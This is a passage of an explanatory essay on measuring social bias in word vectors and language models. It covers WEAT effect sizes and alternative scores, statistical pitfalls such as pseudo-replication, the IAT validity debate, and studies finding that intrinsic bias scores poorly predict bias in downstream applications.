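| | Original | All divided by ten | "Rose" at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the groups' averages | 0.30 | 0.030 | 0.60 |
| Standard deviation | 0.158 | 0.0158 | 0.391 |
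| Effect size | 1.90 | 1.90 | 1.54 |

Dividing every association by ten shrinks the gap and the standard deviation equally, so the effect size stays the same. A developer who removed 90% of every association in a model would see no improvement in the effect size. Moving "rose" doubles the gap but lowers the effect size, because the two flowers now differ so much from each other that the standard deviation more than doubles.

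For this reason, effect sizes can't rank two models by their amount of bias. They also aren't a pure measure of how separate the two groups of target words are. If a test has $n$ target words in two equal groups that don't overlap, a single extreme word can lower the effect size to nearly $2/\sqrt{n-1}$, which is about 0.52 with eight words in each group.

Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Properties of cosine based bias scores for word embeddings*, found a similar reversal in DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. They measured how close stereotypically male and female job titles were to gender terms. A shorter list of jobs separated more cleanly by gender than a longer one, but had a lower effect size. They still think a very large difference in effect size can be informative. In GPT, where the two groups of jobs overlapped heavily, the effect size was low. They advise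 using WEAT, always with its p-value, to confirm that a bias exists, but not to measure its size.

### Two requirements and an alternative score

Schröder and colleagues set two requirements for a bias score. Its highest and lowest possible values should be the same whatever the attribute vectors are, and it should equal its "no bias" value only when every target word is equally close to both groups' terms.

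The effect size meets the first requirement, called "magnitude-comparable", because it always runs from −2 to 2. The name is too strong, because a common range is necessary for two scores to be comparable but not sufficient, as the four-word example shows.

The effect size fails the second requirement. Suppose one group of jobs has gender associations of 0.20 and −0.20, and the other group has the same two values. Both groups average zero, so the effect size is zero, although each of the four jobs leans towards one gender or the other. If all four associations were 0.20, the formula would divide zero by zero. This is a fault only if someone takes a score of zero to mean that the words are neutral, since WEAT tests whether the groups differ, and here they don't.

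Reporting the raw associations instead makes models hard to compare, because a word's association can't exceed the distance between the average vectors of the two attribute lists, and that distance varies by model. For gender terms, Schröder and colleagues measured a distance of 0.20 in DistilRoBERTa and 1.12 in the large version of BERT. An association of 0.15 would be close to the maximum in the first model and far below it in the second.

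The same group had already proposed a score that corrects for this. Schröder, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Metrics for Bias in Word Embeddings*, divide each association by the distance and average the absolute values over all the target words, W. They call the result SAME:

$$b(w)=\frac{s(w,A,B)}{\lVert\hat a-\hat b\rVert},\qquad \text{SAME}=\frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w\in W}|b(w)|$$

Here $\hat a$ and $\hat b$ are the averages of the two attribute lists, after scaling each vector to length 1. If the distance between them in the four-word example were 0.50, the words would score 0.60, 0.40, −0.20 and 0.00, and SAME would be 0.30. If the associations were a tenth as large and the distance stayed the same, SAME would be 0.03. Two companion scores separate a general lean from differences between words. The "skew" is the average of the signed word scores, 0.20 in the first case, and the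 "stereotype" is their standard deviation, 0.32.

SAME measures the magnitude of associations but ignores which group each word belongs to. If "rose" and "wasp" exchanged vectors, the score would be the same, so it can't show that flowers are more strongly associated with pleasantness than insects are. A tester who wants to measure both magnitude and group differences could divide the gap between the groups by the distance, which gives 0.60. Schröder and colleagues considered contrasting words this way but rejected it because opposite associations could again cancel out.

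They tested the scores on 330 versions of BERT that they had trained on sentences pairing occupations with "he" or "she" in known proportions. When they recalculated the scores with a random half of the occupations, WEAT's effect size changed by an average of 4% of its range and SAME by 0.16%. The comparison favors SAME, whose values may occupy only a small part of its range. For single words, the two methods work equally well within any one model because their scores differ only by a constant factor. On average, these single-word scores accounted for about 40% of the variation in the training proportions.

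### Words as the sample

Because the permutation test only regroups the target words, its sample is the list of words, and a longer list can give a much smaller p-value without a larger effect. Kurita and colleagues warn that a large effect size doesn't guarantee greater statistical significance. Three results from Caliskan and colleagues even rank in opposite orders on the two measures:

| Test | Target words per group | Effect size | p-value (rounded up) |
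|---|---|---|---|
| Men's / women's names, career and family | 8 | 1.81 | 0.001 |
| Names from the hiring study, 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words | 16 | 1.50 | 0.0001 |
| Names from the original race IAT | 32 | 1.41 | 0.00000001 |

The p-value for the race test is strong evidence that the two lists of names differ in those GloVe vectors. It doesn't show whether the difference would hold with other pleasant words, texts, training runs or speakers, because the formula regroups only the names.

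A tester has to vary each of these to learn how much it matters. The test of young and old people's names had a p-value of about 0.01 with GloVe, but the effect vanished with word2vec. Retraining can also change the result. For each set of gender proportions, Schröder and colleagues trained five versions of BERT on freshly generated sentences. The spread of the occupations' WEAT associations differed by about 15% on average between the five, and a p-value from any one of them would not reflect that variation.

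### Does averaging create false confidence?

When each of its four lists has eight words, WEAT starts from 256 cosines, 16 for each target word. It reduces these to 16 associations, one per target word, before calculating the effect size or the p-value. Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak (2023) argue in *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* that this reduction hides variation and makes weak evidence look strong.

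Averages vary less than the numbers being averaged. If the cosines are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.08, the difference between two averages of eight cosines each has a standard deviation of 0.04. Dividing the gap between the groups by 0.04 instead of 0.08 doubles the effect size.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak simulated a test of this size with no bias in it. They drew every cosine from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08, about the spread they had seen among neutral words. One set of random numbers gave an effect size of 1.27. They saw nothing unusual in a plot of the individual cosines except a few outliers. T-tests gave a p-value of 0.02 for the cosines with the first attribute list and 0.22 for those with the second. They repeated the simulation 10,000 times and report that around 38% of the effect sizes were at least as extreme as 1.27.

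The 38% figure can't be right for the simulation they describe, because with 16 independent associations, an effect size of 1.27 or more in either direction should occur in about 1% of runs. They also chose that example because it was unusual and had a low p-value.

A weaker version of the argument holds, which is that an effect size from short lists means little without a p-value. In the same set-up, about 35% of runs with no bias would reach an effect size of 0.5 in either direction, and about 12% would reach 0.8, which is conventionally considered large.

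The permutation test already allows for this kind of chance. If the cosines were pure noise, its p-value would fall below 0.05 only about 5% of the time. Averaging is also reasonable when words are the sample, because all 16 cosines for "aster" share one vector, and counting them as 16 independent observations would exaggerate the amount of data. Averaging does hide how small a difference is compared with the spread of individual cosines, and whether a few attribute words produce it, but the simulation doesn't show that averaging makes the p-values wrong.

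### Control words and a hierarchical model

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak argue that a stereotype word's closeness to a group is hard to interpret without knowing how close ordinary words are. So they added two control lists, one of neutral words such as "hamburger" and "pencils", and one of words that describe people without stereotyping them. For the target word "priest", the closest words came from the second control list rather than from any stereotype list.

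They also replaced the single score with a hierarchical Bayesian model of the individual cosine distances (1 minus the cosine similarity). Each target word $w$ has a separate average distance to four kinds of word, $k$: stereotypes of its own group, stereotypes of other groups, human control words and neutral control words. In simplified form, the model is

$$\text{distance}\sim\text{Normal}(\mu_{w,k},\sigma),\qquad \mu_{w,k}\sim\text{Normal}(\bar\mu_k,\tau_k)$$

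The second part links the target words, so if the data on one word are few or noisy, the model pulls the estimate for that word towards the average for all the words. The model gives a range of plausible values for each word and each kind of comparison.

In the gender test on vectors trained on Reddit, stereotypically male and female jobs were both about 0.6 from the gendered words, while the control words were about 0.9 away. The jobs were therefore much closer than the control words to gendered words in general, but there was little sign that each gender was closer to its own stereotype. For religion, a group's own stereotypes weren't systematically closer to it than those of other religions in any of the three sets of vectors. In the test of flowers and insects, the expected attributes were somewhat closer, but the difference from neutral words was very small. A difference that small is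 compatible with WEAT's effect size of 1.50 because it can still be very consistent.

Dobrzeniecka and Urbaniak compare groups by checking whether their ranges overlap. They acknowledge that this is crude, because two ranges can overlap even when the difference is real. The model also has no term for the individual attribute word. If "greedy" is close to every religious word, the model treats each of those distances as independent evidence, which probably makes the ranges too narrow.

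### When 33,600 prompts are not 33,600 observations

The sample size is harder to judge with generative models, because a tester can collect as many answers as the budget allows. Bai and colleagues tested whether the average word-pairing score was above zero and reported a t-value of 76.39 with 33,599 degrees of freedom. The calculation treats all 33,600 answers as independent, although they came from only eight models, 21 stereotypes and four versions of the prompt.

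The 50 runs of each combination show how that model responds to that task, but they provide no information about other models or stereotypes. GPT-4 gave practically the same score in every run on Black and white surnames, so the last 49 runs added almost no information. Counting such repeats as independent observations is called pseudo-replication. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises that the unit for inference is typically the model, the model in a particular condition, or the test item, rather than the single response.

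A hierarchical model separates these sources of variation. In a simple version, each score is an overall average plus a deviation for the model, one for the stereotype, one for the wording and one for the individual run. The variance of the estimated average is then

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{model}}}{8}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{stereotype}}}{21}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{wording}}}{4}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{run}}}{33{,}600}$$

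Suppose the four standard deviations are 0.15, 0.25, 0.05 and 0.50 (invented, but plausible for these data). The standard error is then 0.080, about 25 times the 0.003 that comes from treating every answer as independent. The average score in the study was about 0.27, so an approximate 95% interval would run from 0.11 to 0.43, still above zero but much wider than the 0.26 to 0.28 that independence would give. Doubling the number of runs would barely change the standard error, whereas doubling the number of models would reduce it to 0.071.

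The formula can also help researchers plan a study. *Knowledge without Wisdom* (2026) first estimates the sources of variation, then works out how many models and prompting strategies are needed for a stable average.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because four of the eight models are based on Llama and probably resemble one another. A common alternative to a hierarchical model is to calculate standard errors that allow for clusters of related answers, but *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) notes that these are too small when there are few clusters. A tester who wants to describe only these eight models can drop the first term, but then can't generalise to language models in general.

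Pseudo-replication also affects comparisons between categories. Bai and colleagues rank race as the most biased category by comparing t-values. Race has nine stereotypes and religion has three, so race has three times as many prompts. If both categories had the same average score and spread, the t-value for race would still be 1.7 times as large as the one for religion.

### Refusals

A single score can't handle refusals well, because a refusal is neither a biased answer nor an unbiased one. Suppose one model answers 100 decision questions and follows the stereotype in 70. Another refuses 60 of them and follows the stereotype in 32 of the remaining 40. The second model looks more biased if the tester counts only answered questions (80% against 70%), but it made fewer than half as many stereotyped decisions.

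For the decision tasks in the study by Bai and colleagues, the test's degrees of freedom imply 26,529 usable answers, so about 21% of the prompts produced none. Refusals were most common for guilt and weapons, and for Llama 2 7B and Claude 3 Opus, so the average gives less weight to those topics and models. For the word-pairing test, the degrees of freedom imply a score for all 33,600 prompts, even though the supplement marks some responses as refusals.

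Cohen and Kincaid use two regressions for their sorting task. The first estimates the probability that a model gives a valid answer, and the second estimates the probability that a valid answer is correct. Both allow for differences between models, tests, halves of a test and individual words. Words differed greatly in how often they led to a valid answer. A word one standard deviation above average had about 7.5 times the odds of an average word.

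That variation probably explains why the first regression predicts valid answers more than 98% of the time for every model, even though GPT-5 gave no valid answers for 6% of the words. The prediction seems to describe a typical word, and the failures were concentrated in a few unusual ones.

Separate regressions stop refusals from counting as mistakes, but they can't recover the missing answers. If a model refuses to answer for the words with the strongest stereotypes, the second regression will underestimate the interference. Cohen and Kincaid's regressions account for some words being harder than others, but not for some being more prone to interference, so their intervals may be too narrow for conclusions about words outside the test.

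## When is an association harmful?

An association causes harm only through how a person or system uses it. A link between women and nursing can be an accurate statistic, knowledge of a stereotype, a stereotype applied to one person, or a reason for unequal treatment, and a test can give the same score in all four cases.

Suppose four models take a word-pairing test with seven nursing words and seven engineering words. Each model pairs five of the nursing words with Julia and five of the engineering words with Ben, so each scores 0.43. In use, they behave differently:

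| Request | Answer | What the link is here |
|---|---|---|
| A student asks who works in nursing. | Most nurses are women. | An accurate statistic |
| A teacher asks what is wrong with a picture book in which every nurse is a woman. | The model explains the stereotype. | Knowledge of a stereotype |
| A user asks for a profile of Julia, who works in a hospital. | The model calls her a nurse, but she is a surgeon. | A stereotype applied to an individual |
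| A college asks which of two equally good applicants, Julia or Ben, should get an engineering place. | The model picks Ben and suggests nursing for Julia. | A reason for unequal treatment |

The student and the teacher get good answers. The user gets a false profile of Julia, and the college's model costs her a place.

Even an accurate statistic can lead to unfair guesses about individuals. Suppose a hospital employs 400 nurses, 360 of them women, and 200 doctors, half of them women. A model that labels every woman a nurse and every man a doctor is correct for 460 of the 600 people, but it mislabels all 100 female doctors as nurses and all 40 male nurses as doctors.

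### Prejudice and its consequences

Caliskan-Islam and colleagues argue that prejudice is "identifiable only by its negative consequences". WEAT does the same arithmetic for flowers as for white people's names, and the result doesn't show which association has kept people out of jobs. The researchers don't think developers can remove prejudice from a system entirely, so they want the system to compensate for it.

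Narayanan, one of the three researchers, argues in a blog post, *Language necessarily contains human biases*, that removing associations from a system also removes meaning. He would leave what the system has learned about language intact and change whether it acts on it. In the example, a developer would correct the college's rankings but keep the model's information about who works in nursing.

The computer scientist Hal Daumé III objected in a comment that being male is not part of the meaning of "doctor", even if the two are correlated. Bryson replied that a word's meaning is the set of expectations people have for its use, but conceded that saying all bias is meaning might go too far. If Daumé is right, developers may be able to remove some associations without much loss.

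### Harmful to whom?

Defining prejudice by its consequences helps only if researchers say which consequences they mean. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language software and found that most didn't explain what was harmful, to whom and why. It also compared the harms the papers cited as motivation with the harms their methods addressed.

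| Category | Papers motivated by it | Papers with a method for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocational harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harm | 52 | 43 |
| Questionable correlations | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Of the papers Blodgett and colleagues reviewed, 30 gave allocational harm as a reason for the work, but only four proposed a way to measure or reduce it. They say papers on word vectors were especially likely to cite effects that hadn't been measured, such as stereotypes influencing software that filters résumés. One of their examples of a vague motivation is May and colleagues' paper on SEAT, which says that biased word vectors implicate many systems in "scaling up social injustice" but doesn't explain how.

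Researchers have used the phrase "racial bias" for several different things, including word vectors that place African American names near unpleasant words, software that scores the emotion in a sentence differently when the name changes, and software that rates tweets in African American English as more offensive. The tweet software can harm the people it rates, for instance if a website deletes their tweets. The word vectors concern how text portrays people, and a paper that calls them biased would still have to say who sees the portrayal.

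### Associations worth keeping

Jessica Hullman, in *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?* (2024), responds to Bai and colleagues' tests by asking what a model without bias would look like. To build one, developers would have to remove the unwanted associations for every possible prompt while leaving the others intact. Hullman would probably keep the link between women and yoga, assuming more women do yoga, and would want a model to know that men have historically worked outside the home more often. Bai and colleagues similarly say that a model with no such associations might fail to recognise a stereotype.

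These examples defend a model that knows such facts, but not one that assumes Julia does yoga.

Hullman's second argument is that the size of an effect depends on whether a tester samples different prompts, models or rounds of later training, and that researchers have no agreed standard for any of these. With so many possible prompts, someone who looks for a large effect can usually find one. Hullman suggests giving more weight to tasks that people are likely to set, such as ranking résumés, and comparing the model with the alternative, such as human recruiters working alone.

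How often a request comes up is a better guide to harm than the size of the association score, but it shouldn't be the only consideration. A rare request can matter a great deal if the answer decides whether someone gets medical treatment.

Readers of the post disagreed about what an accurate model would be. One asked whether a model that portrays 85 of 100 successful chief executives as men is biased or realistic. Another answered that models learn from whatever text is available, so their associations don't match the world as it is or the world people want.

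### What the name of a test promises

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure. Axt, Buttrick and Feng (2023), in *A Comparative Investigation of the Predictive Validity of Four Indirect Measures*, distinguish a test's procedure, its outcome and the construct it is meant to assess. In the nursing example, the procedure is a prompt with 14 words, the outcome is 0.43, and the construct is whatever the tester means by "gender bias". The 0.43 is calculated from the answers, but interpreting it as a measure of gender bias requires further evidence.

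One sign that a test is valid is that its results agree with those of other tests of the same bias. GPT-4 scored 1.00 on the race test with the labels "black" and "white" and 0.00 with surnames, so at least one version is a poor measure of racial bias. Things a test isn't meant to measure also shouldn't affect its scores, yet WEAT found gender associations in shuffled text, where only word frequency could have produced them.

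WEAT has a good claim to measure how closely certain words lie together in a set of vectors, but calling that prejudice is harder to justify. If prejudice is bias with harmful consequences, WEAT can't measure it, because the score is calculated without data on those consequences and could at most predict them.

The psychologist Samuel Messick counted the consequences of using a test as part of its construct validity. By that standard, a word-pairing test could be valid for choosing which stereotypes to investigate but not for certifying hiring software as fair.

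### Does the human IAT predict behaviour?

Psychologists have argued for years over whether people with higher IAT scores discriminate more. Their main evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool correlations from many studies. Greenwald and three colleagues published the first, *Understanding and using the Implicit Association Test*, in 2009, and Oswald and colleagues published a more critical one in 2013. The largest, *Relationship Between the Implicit Association Test and Intergroup Behavior* (2018), is by Kurdi, Seitchik and colleagues, including Greenwald.

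| Meta-analysis | Behaviour covered | Average correlation with the IAT |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | All subjects, including consumer choices and politics | 0.274 |
| 2009 | Black–white relations only | 0.236 |
| 2013 | Black–white relations only | 0.148 |
| 2018 | Behaviour towards social groups | 0.10 |

A correlation of 0.10 accounts for 1% of the variation in behaviour. In the 2009 data, people's own statements predicted behaviour better than the IAT did overall (a correlation of 0.361), but worse on race (0.117).

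Greenwald, Banaji and Nosek (2015), in *Statistically Small Effects of the Implicit Association Test*, attribute most of the gap between the 2009 and 2013 figures to differences in which results each team included. The 2013 team counted 33 correlations between race IATs and behaviour towards white people alone, which averaged −0.02. Applying the 2009 team's inclusion rules to the 2013 data gives an average correlation of 0.204. But they also admit that researchers have no strong theoretical reason to expect those 33 correlations to be zero, since a race IAT depends as much on attitudes to white people as on attitudes to Black people.

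They also argue that small correlations can matter. Using New York police stop figures, they suppose that officers' IAT scores correlate at 0.148 with how disproportionately the officers stop Black people. If every officer scored one standard deviation below the average instead of one above, the gap between Black and white stops would shrink by 9,976 a year, or 5.7% of all stops. Small differences also accumulate. If one group has a 99% chance of fair treatment each time and another has 98%, then after 25 occasions about 78% of the first group and 60% of the second will have been treated fairly every time.

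Oswald and colleagues replied in *Using the IAT to Predict Ethnic and Racial Discrimination* that all the meta-analyses, whatever their methods, show that the IAT is a poor predictor. The psychologist Ulrich Schimmack objects on the website Replication Index that a correlation between IAT scores and behavior doesn't show that whatever the IAT measures affects behavior. That is a serious problem for the police example, which assumes that whatever lowered officers' scores would also lead them to stop fewer Black people.

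Kurdi and colleagues think a single average is misleading. Their 90% prediction interval for a new study's true correlation runs from −0.14 to 0.32. The average correlation was 0.37 in studies with the most suitable designs and 0.02 in those with the least suitable, but these groups contained only 13 and 6 studies. The median sample was 40 people, too few to reliably detect a correlation below 0.43, and Kurdi and colleagues say many of the studies should never have taken place.

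After allowing for measurement error, they found that the IAT and people's own statements each improved the prediction of behaviour, with standardised coefficients of 0.14 and 0.11. Schimmack (2021), in *Invalid Claims about the Validity of Implicit Association Tests*, points out that a coefficient of 0.14 explains about 2% of the variation in behaviour, and that a real IAT would explain less because its scores contain errors.

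Schimmack mainly criticizes the IAT's construct validity. A reanalysis of earlier data found no sign that IATs measure anything separate from the attitudes people report, only that they measure those attitudes with more error. The test's creators first presented it as a way to measure a part of the mind that questions can't reach, and later as a measure of the strength of associations. Schimmack compares the later description to saying that a thermometer measures the expansion of mercury, which is true but leaves out that people use thermometers to measure temperature.

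Schimmack reports that one group of defenders fitted a different statistical model to the same data and found that race and politics IATs did improve the prediction, while another group cited the 2018 meta-analysis and said the findings fit how many researchers already think about implicit attitudes. Schimmack rejects both replies. A separate set of studies, *Specificity and incremental predictive validity of implicit attitudes*, supports the defenders, with a pooled coefficient of 0.12 for IATs on race and hair after controlling for self-reports.

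The two sides disagree less about what a single score can show. In *Best research practices for using the Implicit Association Test*, Greenwald, Brendl and colleagues (2021) report that people's scores on two occasions correlate at only 0.50 on average, and say that one IAT can't diagnose an individual. Like Bai and colleagues, they use "implicit" to mean only "indirectly measured".

### Which doubts apply to language models?

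An association score may reflect knowledge rather than attitude, in people as well as in models. *Decoupling the Conflicting Evaluative Meanings in Automatically Activated Race-Based Associations* reports that race IAT scores partly reflect a link between Black people and oppression. When the researchers removed that part statistically, the scores matched people's stated attitudes more closely. A language model's scores may partly reflect descriptions of mistreatment in its training text, as with "transgender" and "harassment" in the pairing test.

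The IAT, WEAT and word-pairing tests also share a weakness because they all compare two groups. Axt and colleagues found that an IAT with only the stigmatised group predicted people's answers about policies, contact and behaviour better than the standard version. In the standard version, associations with the other group diluted the result. A WEAT score could lose predictive power in the same way.

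Low reliability is less of a problem for models. Fixed word vectors give exactly the same WEAT score every time, and a tester can average many answers from a generative model. If single scores have a reliability of $r$, the average of $k$ scores has a reliability of

$$r_k=\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}$$

If a single score has a reliability of $r$ = 0.50, the average of eight scores has a reliability of 0.89, the same figure Greenwald and colleagues report for people who took eight IATs. The average of fifty would have a reliability of 0.98. Averaging reduces only random error, so a badly chosen word list will produce consistent but wrong results.

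The correlation of 0.10 doesn't apply to language models, because it describes differences between people. Researchers need separate experiments to find out whether a model's associations predict its behaviour. Those experiments can also test causes more directly than studies of people can, because a researcher can change an association inside a model and see whether its decisions change.

The argument that small effects add up is stronger for models than for people. Recruiters have different biases, some of which cancel out across employers, but a single model may screen applicants for thousands of employers and favor the same group each time. Even a small effect on its decisions is then important, but a small association matters only if it has such an effect.

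### Published text and internal vectors

An association in published text can itself be a representational harm, because the text portrays a group to its readers. Blodgett and colleagues argue that this harm counts in its own right. People pick up beliefs about groups partly from language, and repeated stereotypes of Black women in literature and the news, for example, help justify their continued oppression. If a careers website publishes a hundred model-written profiles in which the women are helpful and the men are leaders, the profiles are harmful even if no employer acts on them.

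An association in a model's internal vectors can harm someone only if it affects text that people read or decisions about that person, and the rest of the model may weaken or reverse it before then. If a product displays the association directly, as a thesaurus would by listing the words closest to "woman", the association can itself become a portrayal of women.

A published text can associate women with nursing without doing harm. A history of nursing, for example, will mention many women. One story about Julia at a wedding is also harmless, but a child whose schoolbooks contain fifty such stories, and none about Julia at an office, may learn the stereotype that links women with family rather than work.

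## Did bias in word vectors predict bias in the applications built on them?

Bias in word vectors mostly did not predict bias in the applications built on them. Between 2019 and 2023, researchers compared association scores with the behaviour of working systems, such as classifiers that flag hate speech. The correlations were usually weak, sometimes negative, and rarely consistent across set-ups. The systems are now old, but much of the current doubt about association tests comes from these studies.

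### Recovering gender from altered vectors

An early warning came from *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019), which examined two sets of word vectors that researchers had altered to reduce gender bias. The first was the Google News vectors after Bolukbasi and colleagues had removed the gender direction. The second came from a version of GloVe that concentrates gender information in one number in each vector, which users can then drop. Both methods had greatly reduced the score they targeted, a word's position on the line between "he" and "she".

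Gonen and Goldberg took the 5,000 words that had leaned most strongly male or female in the original vectors, half in each direction, leaving out words like "mother" that are gendered by definition. They trained a classifier on the altered vectors of 1,000 of these words to predict which way each had leaned, and tested it on the other 4,000. In a second experiment, a program sorted the 1,000 words with the strongest lean into two clusters without any information about gender. Guessing would be right about half the time.

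| Vectors | Classifier, ordinary vectors | Classifier, altered vectors | Clusters, ordinary vectors | Clusters, altered vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News, gender direction removed | 98.25% | 88.88% | 99.9% | 92.5% |
| GloVe, gender number dropped | 98.65% | 96.53% | 100% | 85.6% |

The classifier could still do this because the altered words kept most of their old neighbours. "Nurse" was no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it was still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver". Suppose the vectors for "nurse" and "receptionist" have length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.60, and each has a cosine of 0.30 with the gender direction. That direction contributes 0.30 × 0.30 = 0.09 to their similarity. Once it is gone, the similarity is

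$$\frac{0.60-0.09}{1-0.09}\approx 0.56$$

so the two words are nearly as close as before.

WEAT still detected some of the bias that remained in the altered vectors. When Gonen and Goldberg used first names to represent men and women, all three of WEAT's gender tests gave significant results in both sets of vectors, although one p-value was just below 0.05.

These figures come from the most strongly gendered words and a classifier trained to detect gender. Gonen and Goldberg argue that résumé-screening software could pick up the same cues, but they didn't build any. They did show that a low score on one measure doesn't mean the gender information is gone.

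### Raising and lowering the bias on purpose

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether reducing bias in word vectors reduces it in applications, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. They made sets of vectors with more and less bias, built a system on each set, and checked across hundreds of models whether a system's bias rose and fell with the WEAT score of its vectors.

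They changed the bias in two ways. The first was to edit the training text. Deleting sentences that fit a stereotype, such as one about a female housekeeper, should lower the bias, and deleting sentences that contradict the stereotype should raise it. They never removed more than 5% of the text. The second was to move the finished vectors, for example by pushing "she" and "housekeeper" apart or pulling them together. They didn't use Bolukbasi and colleagues' method, because Gonen and Goldberg had shown that it leaves a word's neighbours in place.

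The vectors came from word2vec and FastText, and the systems did two kinds of task:

- **Coreference** means working out who a pronoun refers to. The test sentences came from WinoBias, a set in which the right answer sometimes fits a stereotype about jobs and sometimes contradicts it. In "The nurse treated the farmer because she was screaming", the system should link "she" to the farmer.
- **Hate-speech detection** means flagging abusive tweets. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues labelled 10,000 English test tweets by whether they targeted men, women or neither. For Spanish, they used existing data on abuse of women and of migrants.

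For each system, they measured how much precision and recall differed between groups. Precision is the share of flagged tweets that are abusive, and recall is the share of abusive tweets that the system flags. A gap in precision can mean the system censors harmless tweets about one group more often, while a gap in recall means it lets through more abuse of one group.

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the English systems with WEAT's three gender tests, using words such as "he" and "sister" in place of names. An existing Spanish translation of WEAT gave misleading results because nearly all its science and arts words were grammatically feminine (*ciencia*, *geometría*, *novela*). The researchers therefore wrote a new Spanish gender test with balanced lists, and another test that compares names common among migrants with other names.

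If WEAT were a dependable guide, all 32 combinations of test, program and task measure should show a clear positive correlation.

| Task | word2vec | FastText |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, English | Moderate positive, for precision and recall | None |
| Hate speech about men and women, English | None overall | None overall |
| Hate speech about women, Spanish | None | Moderate negative, for precision |
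| Hate speech about migrants, Spanish | Negative for precision, in some conditions | Positive for recall, only after editing the text |

The "none overall" result for the English tweets combines two opposite correlations. With recall, the correlation was positive when the researchers moved the finished vectors and negative when they edited the training text, and the two cancelled out. So even for one task in one language, a higher WEAT score could go with either more or less bias in the application, depending on how a developer had changed the score.

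This is stronger evidence than a comparison of ready-made models, because the researchers changed the bias and kept the rest of the system the same. But the Spanish experiments had fewer data points, and Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues think the one positive result for migrants is probably noise. The researchers also measured bias with WEAT's effect size, which misses proportional changes in the associations, so a measure of the raw associations might have predicted bias in the applications better.

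### Nineteen language models

The result for word2vec and FastText might not have applied to models with contextual vectors. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared 19 such models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. Its intrinsic measures included CEAT, which uses vectors from real sentences, and Kurita and colleagues' log probability score.

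Cao and colleagues used classifiers in two of their tasks, one for toxic comments and one for hate speech, and measured how often each wrongly flagged harmless text that mentioned a group. In the other two, the models continued sentences from Wikipedia, and software scored the continuations for toxicity or for positive and negative tone. For every measure, the researchers calculated how much the scores varied between groups, then correlated that variance across models.

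| Task measure | Gender, CEAT | Gender, log probability | Race, CEAT | Race, log probability | Religion, CEAT | Religion, log probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | −0.12 | 0.26 | −0.06 | −0.37 | 0.28 | −0.37 |
| Hate speech | −0.12 | 0.10 | −0.05 | 0.73 | 0.23 | −0.38 |
| Toxicity of written text | 0.21 | −0.28 | 0.41 | −0.34 | 0.19 | −0.53 |
| Tone of written text | −0.03 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.30 | −0.42 | −0.58 |

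Eleven of the 24 correlations are positive and 13 are negative, and they average 0.01. On average, a developer who chose the model with the lowest CEAT score would have done no better than by choosing at random.

The individual figures are imprecise. Seven of the models weren't suited to writing text, so the last two rows cover only 12. With that few models, a correlation has to be above about 0.58 to be significant, so a real but moderate relationship could easily go undetected in any one cell. Variance also doesn't reflect which groups are treated worse, so a model that is harsh about one religion gets the same score as a model that is equally harsh about another.

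### Measures that disagree with each other

An intrinsic measure can't predict much if a small change to it changes its results. Delobelle, Tokpo and colleagues tested for this in *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2022) by using the same version of BERT throughout and drawing 20 random sets of professions. Some sets should show more gender bias than others, and all versions of a test should roughly agree on which ones.

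Bias in word vectors often didn't predict bias in the applications built on them. Bias scores could also change with the sentence used for the test. With SEAT's method, which reads one vector for the whole sentence, scores from "The ___ is a person" and "It is the ___", with a profession in the blank, had a correlation of −0.48, although both sentences are meant to add almost no meaning. Reading only the profession word's vector gave more consistent results.

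Disagreement of this kind limits what the scores can predict. If two scores have a correlation of $r$, they can't both correlate with some third quantity by more than

$$\sqrt{\frac{1+r}{2}}$$

For $r$ = −0.48, the limit is 0.51, so at least one of the two sentences must be a mediocre predictor of any application's bias across those sets of professions.

Delobelle and colleagues also compared several intrinsic measures with three task measures and found no tangible evidence that the two were related. This comparison is weak because it covers only five models, too few for even a correlation of 0.85 to be significant. In one of the tasks, BiasInBios, a system predicts people's occupations from their online biographies, and the score is how much more often it is right for one gender. Most intrinsic measures correlated negatively with this score. The researchers say they expected this because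 a higher BiasInBios score means more bias. But a higher SEAT score also means more bias, so if SEAT were a useful test, its correlation with BiasInBios should be positive.

### Fair to whom?

All of these task measures concern text *about* a group. Cabello, Jørgensen and Søgaard (2023) argue in *On the Independence of Association Bias and Empirical Fairness in Language Models* that associations may be unrelated to whether a system works equally well for the people who *use* it.

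They imagine a country with four regions and a program that labels messages as positive, negative or neutral. Southerners use "northern" as an insult, northerners use "eastern", easterners use "western" and westerners use "southern". Nobody uses the word for their own region. The program learns that "northern" is negative, which is an association bias against northerners. If a developer removes this bias, the program works no better for northerners, because they never write "northern". It may work worse for southerners, because it no longer recognises one of their two negative words.

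How much accuracy drops for southerners depends on the program. If each message is one word and the program guesses at random among the three labels when the word is "northern", accuracy for southerners drops from 100% to 83%. If it uses the most common label instead, accuracy stays at 100%, because half of all messages are negative. The change doesn't help northerners in either case.

It would help northerners only if they used the word "northern" more than other people do, or differently. Cabello and colleagues call this the in-group affinity assumption and collect evidence against it. On Twitter, for example, Democrats mentioned Trump and the Republican party more often than Republicans did. Slurs that a group has reclaimed are an exception, because its members use them differently from other people.

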